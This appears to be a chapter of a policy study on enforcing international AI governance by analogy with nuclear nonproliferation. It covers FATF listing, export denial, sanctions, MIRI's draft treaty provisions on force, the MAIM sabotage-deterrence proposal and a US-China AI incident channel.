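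Rewarding countries for good behavior can also encourage others to misbehave first, as critics of the Nuclear Suppliers Group's exception for India argued. A regime can limit this by offering the same terms to every country that joins, instead of negotiating a larger reward for the country that seems most threatening.

Libya is the best-known case of a country giving up a secret nuclear programme in return for better relations. Libyan officials approached British intelligence in March 2003, just before the invasion of Iraq. In October, American, German and Italian authorities diverted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, and on 19 December Muammar Gaddafi's government announced it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. American aircraft took about 25 tonnes of equipment and documents to Tennessee the following month. The United States lifted most of its trade sanctions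 in 2004 and removed Libya from its list of terrorism sponsors in 2006.

President Bush's supporters credited the invasion of Iraq with Libya's decision to give up its weapons programmes. Martin Indyk, a Middle East official under President Clinton, replied that Libya had already offered to do so in secret talks in 1999. But Libya kept buying centrifuges from A.Q. Khan's network afterwards, so the offer may not have been sincere. Bruce Jentleson and Christopher Whytock argue in *Who "Won" Libya?* (2005) that the combination of pressure and credible rewards worked where force or sanctions alone had not. This is the most plausible account, since Gaddafi had reasons to fear the United States in 2003 and a good deal to gain.

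The deal looked much worse to other governments after 2011, when NATO aircraft helped Libyan rebels overthrow Gaddafi and the rebels killed him. That year, North Korea's foreign ministry said Libya's disarmament had been a way to make the country easier to invade. NATO intervened because Gaddafi was attacking his own population, and his unfinished nuclear programme might never have produced a bomb. Even so, a leader considering a similar offer must now ask whether the next American president will honour it.

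### Public listing

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded in 1989, sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. It cannot punish countries, but three times a year it publishes two lists of those that don't meet its standards. The "grey list" names countries that have agreed to fix their weaknesses under closer monitoring. The "black list" names those with the most serious failings, and FATF asks all countries to treat business with them as high-risk. In October 2025 the black list contained only North Korea, Iran and Myanmar.

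FATF mainly uses published criteria to decide which countries to list. Its assessors grade each country on 40 recommendations, mostly about its laws, and on 11 outcomes, which concern whether the laws work. In the round of evaluations that followed FATF's 2012 standards, a country faced review if it received one of the two lowest grades on at least 20 recommendations, or the lowest grade on at least six outcomes. It could also face review for refusing to take part. The country normally had a year to improve before FATF decided whether to list it. A country leaves the grey list by completing an agreed action plan, which FATF confirms with a visit. Pakistan had to complete 34 items and left the list in October 2022, after more than four years.

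Researchers disagree about how much grey-listing reduces flows of money into a country. In *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold studied 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017, using machine learning to choose which other economic factors to control for. They estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. In *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (2016), Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki used bank payment records and found that listed countries received up to 10% fewer payments from abroad but sent about as many as before. A 2017 study by Svetlana Balakina and colleagues found no general effect on cross-border banking.

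The largest estimate deserves some caution, because a country with failing institutions may lose investment for the same reasons that put it on the list. The United Arab Emirates attracted record foreign investment in 2023 while grey-listed. The evidence that listing changes laws is better. Julia Morse found in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) that listed countries were quicker to make terrorist financing a crime. Banks and investors did much of the enforcing by treating the list as a warning.

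An AI body could copy FATF's listing system before any treaty was in force. It could list countries that had no law requiring incident reports, or no official with the power to inspect a laboratory. FATF assesses countries outside its membership, so an AI list could likewise cover countries that never joined an AI regime, without claiming that they had broken its rules. If the criteria were published, a listed country would also know what to fix, which most entries on the US Entity List don't make clear.

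It would be hard to find anyone to enforce a list for AI the way banks enforce FATF's. Banks check those lists because regulators can fine them for handling dirty money, but a business that buys a cheap AI service faces no similar penalty if the supplier comes from a badly regulated country. Insurers and large cloud companies might take on this role if governments made them partly liable for harm. A list would also have little effect on a laboratory that sold nothing.

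### Denial of supplies

The Nuclear Suppliers Group denies exports to countries that refuse full inspection. Until 1992, its guidelines required nuclear safeguards only on what a buyer imported and on material made with it. A country could therefore run an imported reactor under inspection and a secret one of its own. In April 1992, after inspectors uncovered Iraq's hidden programme, the group agreed in Warsaw on the full-scope rule, under which a non-nuclear-weapon state must accept safeguards on all its nuclear material before members will sell it reactors, fuel or other specialised nuclear items. The group also agreed to control "dual-use" goods, such as precision machine tools, that have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses.

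The full-scope rule was designed for countries that had never joined the NPT, because the treaty already required its non-nuclear-weapon members to accept full-scope inspection. The rule had exceptions for existing contracts and safety emergencies, which suppliers interpreted too broadly. In 2001 Russia used the safety exception to send fuel to India's Tarapur reactors, over the objections of most other members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The rule hurt India's power industry but did not persuade India to give up its weapons, and the group exempted India in 2008.

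Denial works best when the buyer cannot make the product. R. Scott Kemp argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) that buyers can make centrifuges, since small teams in several countries built workable ones with fairly basic equipment and little outside help. Advanced AI chips seem harder to make for now, since no country has produced a competitive one without machines and materials from several others.

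The United States is still tightening its chip controls. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from using restricted chips in other countries' data centres. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that exporters now need licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, except for companies headquartered in the United States. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Nvidia's H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy under licence (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

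There are signs that the export controls are having an effect, but also that they are being evaded. The latest restrictions have reportedly slowed work on some Chinese models, according to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*. In early December, however, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a congressional hearing that he believed people were smuggling computers containing his company's chips.

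Denial also encourages the buyer to find a substitute. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that his company was training its next Qwen model on its own chips, and DeepSeek is reportedly using chips from Huawei. Bessent noted that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s, but he thought the Chinese replacements were probably many years behind. If he is right, the controls will keep working for some time; otherwise, the United States will have lost some of its influence over China's developers, and Nvidia will have a new competitor.

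Under the full-scope rule, a country could buy reactors if it accepted full nuclear safeguards. American chip controls may slow a Chinese company down, but they give it no reason to open its data centres to inspectors, because doing so would not earn it the right to buy chips.

Exporters of AI can also withhold supplies. Beijing has proposed its own export controls on Chinese AI tools that were trained on sensitive data and are capable of hacking. Each power could then refuse to sell to a country outside both alliances unless that country avoided the other power's products.

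### Sanctions

Sanctions go further than denial because they restrict trade unrelated to the dangerous technology. The UN Security Council first imposed them on North Korea in October 2006, after its first nuclear test, and they initially covered mainly weapons and luxury goods. By the end of 2017 the Council had banned North Korea's exports of coal, iron, seafood and textiles and capped its imports of refined petroleum at 500,000 barrels a year.

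The sanctions did great economic damage. South Korea's trade agency estimated that North Korea's exports fell by more than 90%, from about $2.8 billion in 2016 to about $240 million in 2018. But North Korea kept its weapons and continued to make material for more. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in 2025 that the country had about 50 warheads. North Korea also found other income. The FBI blamed it for stealing about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025.

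Enforcement also weakened in March 2024, when Russia, which was buying North Korean shells for its war in Ukraine, vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored the sanctions. An AI regime that relied on the Security Council would face the same problem whenever a permanent member wanted to protect a partner or itself.

North Korea may be a misleading test, however. Nicholas Miller, a political scientist, argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that sanctions work mainly through the threat of imposing them. A government that depends on American trade or protection will not start a weapons programme if it expects to lose them as a result. The governments that go ahead are mostly those with little to lose, so sanctions seem to fail when observers look only at the countries under them.

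This selection effect could be large. Suppose 20 countries are considering building a nuclear bomb and the threat of sanctions deters 16. The four most isolated countries go ahead and don't stop when sanctions are imposed. The record would contain four cases of sanctions and no successes, even though the threat had deterred 80% of the countries.

Miller tested his argument with data on countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000, and with a new dataset of American nonproliferation sanctions. Congress made the threat of sanctions credible in the late 1970s by passing laws that cut off aid to countries importing or exporting certain nuclear technology. After that, countries that depended more on the United States were less likely to start weapons programmes, while sanctions rarely stopped programmes already under way. His case studies cover South Korea and Taiwan, which both gave up weapons work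 under American pressure. South Korea cancelled its purchase of a French plutonium-separation plant in 1976 after Washington threatened the two countries' wider relationship.

The statistics cannot completely separate the effect of threatened sanctions from that of other changes in the same period, such as growing membership of the NPT and tighter export rules. The estimates are also less certain because few countries ever started weapons programmes. But the argument fits the cases well. For AI, it implies that members should announce penalties before a country has built its own large training clusters, and should expect the threat to influence countries that rely on American or Chinese suppliers much more than it influences the United States or China.

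### Whether joining pays

An example with invented numbers shows how denial and sanctions work together. Suppose a country can gain 10 units by staying outside an AI treaty and training whatever it likes, or 3 by joining. If it stays out, it loses 4 units because it can't get chips. It also faces a 50% chance of sanctions that would take away another 8, an expected loss of 4. Staying out is therefore worth 10 − 4 − 4 = 2, so the country does better by joining.

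If smuggled chips halve what the country loses from being denied supplies, staying out is worth 10 − 2 − 4 = 4, and the country stays out. The table shows several ways members could respond.

| Situation | Staying out | Joining | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial works | 2 | 3 | Join |
| Smuggling halves the cost of denial | 4 | 3 | Stay out |
| Smuggling continues, but members add 2 units of inducements | 4 | 5 | Join |
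| Smuggling continues, but the chance of sanctions rises to 90% | 0.8 | 3 | Join |

Joining becomes worthwhile when the chance of sanctions exceeds (V − D − J) / S, where V is the gain from staying out, D is the loss from denial of supplies, J is the value of joining and S is the loss from sanctions. This threshold is 37.5% if denial works and rises to 62.5% if there is smuggling. Members may struggle to make sanctions that likely, because sanctions hurt their own exporters and each government would prefer others to impose them.

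A country's choice to join or stay out depends on how likely it thinks sanctions are. If its leaders put the chance at 25%, staying out is worth 4 even when nobody smuggles chips. Inducements have an advantage because members can deliver them on a known date, so a country does not have to guess whether they will come.

Sanctions and denial of supplies would not be enough to bring in a government that sees the technology as essential to its survival. If staying out were worth 30 units to it instead of 10, the same measures would still leave it with 18, even if sanctions were certain. North Korea's leaders probably see nuclear weapons this way. A country that believed the first superintelligence would decide who ruled the world might see AI the same way, and some of MIRI's supporters would then see force as the only response left.

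### Protective Actions in the MIRI draft

Article XII of MIRI's draft treaty lets members take "Protective Actions" against a project they believe is aimed at superintelligence. These can include cyber sabotage, seizure of chip clusters, and military strikes on AI hardware and supporting facilities. The target can be a member, a non-party, or a company.

The draft allows such an attack only if credible evidence shows that the project is under way or about to start, and only if the attack is necessary and proportionate. Except in emergencies, members should already have tried measures such as sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. They must limit harm to civilians "wherever practical", and they may not use the attack to take territory or resources or to change a government.

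The attacking country must also publish a statement when the operation begins, or as soon as security allows. It must explain the operation's purpose, identify the targeted activities and equipment, state what would end the operation, and promise to stop once that happens. The operation must end if the treaty's agency certifies that the activity has ceased, if the target verifiably gives up or destroys the equipment, or if the attacking country itself decides that the threat has passed.

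Afterwards, the agency's 15-member Executive Council reviews the attack and reports to all members. If it finds the attack unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it can demand more monitoring of the attacker, take away some of its AI hardware or call for sanctions. It could also recommend Protective Actions against the attacker, although members seem very unlikely to bomb American or Chinese data centres to punish either country for an attack.

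These conditions are stricter than those most governments have accepted for preventive attacks. The requirement to state an end point is particularly useful because it would make a limited strike less likely to grow into a war. But the country that wants to attack judges the evidence, decides whether there is an emergency and chooses when to publish its reasons. A better rule would require the council to vote first unless the attack could not wait a few days, and a country that used this exception could still be penalised. MIRI might object that a vote would warn the target, but a data centre with tens of thousands of chips cannot be moved in a few days, so the main risk is that the developer would copy its model elsewhere.

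The treaty would also ask other members not to retaliate against a properly conducted attack. The country under attack may retaliate anyway, especially if it has nuclear weapons.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a way to threaten AI projects without a treaty. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They call their scheme Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction.

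They argue that a state with a large lead in AI could either dominate its rivals or lose control of its system, and that rivals would see both outcomes as threats to their survival. AI projects are fairly easy to disrupt because they depend on large data centres, power supplies and staff whom a foreign government can bribe or blackmail. A rival could therefore sabotage any state's bid for dominance, and if every state expects this, none should make one.

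The sabotage would escalate in steps. A state would begin by spying on a rival's project, then covertly degrade its training runs, then attack its data centres or their power supplies with cyber weapons. It would bomb the data centres only if these steps failed. Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to make these steps clear in advance, build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people, and develop ways to verify what rivals are doing. They also want states to keep chips and model weights away from terrorists, whom the threat of sabotage would be less likely to deter.

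Critics have mainly attacked the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A country that suffered a nuclear attack would know it had happened, but nobody can say exactly when an AI project becomes dangerous enough to sabotage. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation doubted that states could rely on sabotage to stop a determined rival, and worried that attempts could lead to war between nuclear powers. David Abecassis of MIRI argued that the scheme lacked a clear line that states must not cross, and that any such line would have to come early enough for an attack to work. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, argued that a state might miss a breakthrough that needed little extra hardware, or attack because it wrongly thought it had seen one.

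Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered these objections in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They suggested watching for "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with little human help. Such a project would need a lot of computing power and be hard to hide from a capable intelligence service. They also pointed out that nuclear deterrence worked during the Cold War despite unclear red lines, and that a first act of sabotage does not have to succeed completely, because a state can try again.

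This reply deals better with hidden projects than with gradual ones. AI systems already do part of the research at leading laboratories, and their share could rise with no obvious point at which a rival should act. Each act of sabotage also gives the victim another chance to retaliate, and the victim cannot easily tell whether the attacker means to delay one training run or to cripple its economy. Governments probably would consider sabotage if they felt desperate, as the scheme assumes. That is a reason to agree on limits and ways to communicate, but weak evidence that threats alone would keep the peace.

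### Attacks on nuclear programmes

States have considered attacking nuclear programmes far more often than they have attacked them. Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps collected every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 for *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010) and compared pairs of countries statistically. A country was more likely to attack, or seriously consider attacking, another's nuclear facilities if the two had recently fought, if their foreign policies differed sharply, or if the country building the facilities was highly autocratic.

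These results support the worry that the use of force depends as much on hostility as on capability. Two countries with the same reactor could face very different risks of attack, and identical AI models would probably draw different responses in an allied country than in a rival one. The study explains when states use force but does not measure whether force works.

Kreps and Fuhrmann concluded in *Attacking the Atom* (2011) that attacks could delay a programme, but only under limited conditions. Iraq and Syria show how much those conditions matter. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor, which was about to start operating under IAEA inspection. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, drawing on Iraqi sources in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), argues that the attack led Saddam Hussein to begin a larger, covert effort to enrich uranium. Inspectors discovered that effort only after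 the 1991 war.

Israel had more lasting success in September 2007, when it destroyed a reactor that Syria was secretly building at al-Kibar. Syria is not known to have tried again. It had relied on North Korean help and had few nuclear specialists, whereas Iraq had its own scientists and plenty of oil money. An attack seems most likely to work against a country that cannot replace what it has lost.

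Iran had thousands of centrifuges and experienced engineers when Israel began bombing its nuclear sites on 13 June 2025. American bombers attacked Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June. The Iranian government counted more than 1,000 deaths in the twelve-day war, and Iranian missiles killed about 30 people in Israel. An early American intelligence assessment, which leaked within days, put the delay to Iran's programme at a few months. The Pentagon later said the delay was probably closer to two years.

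Nobody outside Iran can now check either estimate, because inspectors have been unable to verify its enriched uranium since the bombing started. The strikes destroyed or damaged a lot of equipment. They may also have given Iran's leaders a stronger reason to want a bomb, and they left other governments less able to notice if Iran built one. It is too early to say which effect will be larger.

An attack on a data centre would probably cause a shorter delay than an attack on an enrichment plant. Developers have built a frontier data centre in about four months, and a model's weights may survive in another building. The main difficulty would be replacing the chips. At the MIRI draft's price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, a cluster of 100,000 would cost around $3 billion. A rich developer could pay that if anyone would sell it the chips. The effect of force against AI would therefore depend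 heavily on denial of supplies, and where denial was already working well, there might be few targets to attack.

### The channel between the United States and China

The United States and China are each too powerful for the other to coerce easily, and no inspection regime covers both. Diplomacy between them has so far concentrated on accidents. They held a first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel between them for reporting AI incidents.

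The US and Chinese accounts differ slightly. The White House said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026" and called the subject "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term. China's State Council said "in November 2026" and called it AI. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. Neither text defines what counts as an incident.

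Experts disagree about what should trigger a warning. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, suggests that an AI agent breaking into computers in either country is one likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a higher threshold, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents during research from deliberate attacks and thinks that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

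A low threshold seems better at first, if technical staff handle the messages. A break-in that does little damage can still look like an attack by a foreign government, and an early explanation could prevent retaliation. Leaders would stop paying attention if they received every report, so only the most serious should go to them. Triolo adds that each government would first need domestic rules requiring its main AI companies to report serious incidents.

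A more precise model is the 1971 agreement that required the United States and the Soviet Union to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that could lead to the detonation of a nuclear weapon. Hotlines can fail because one side refuses to answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. An AI channel would need staff with standing permission to reply, even during a political crisis.

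Preparations for the next exchange continued through November. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reported that Bessent expected to advance the dialogue at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. When Trump and Xi met there on 19 November, Xi called for closer communication on AI's safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions, but VOA found no mention of this in any written statement from the talks.

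The two governments then set the next dialogue for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. Three days before it, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026) argued in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* that the countries should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Neither government appears to have published an account of the meeting by early December, so it is unclear whether it took place. The channel may also have been agreed but not set up, since neither side has said who would answer a call. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.
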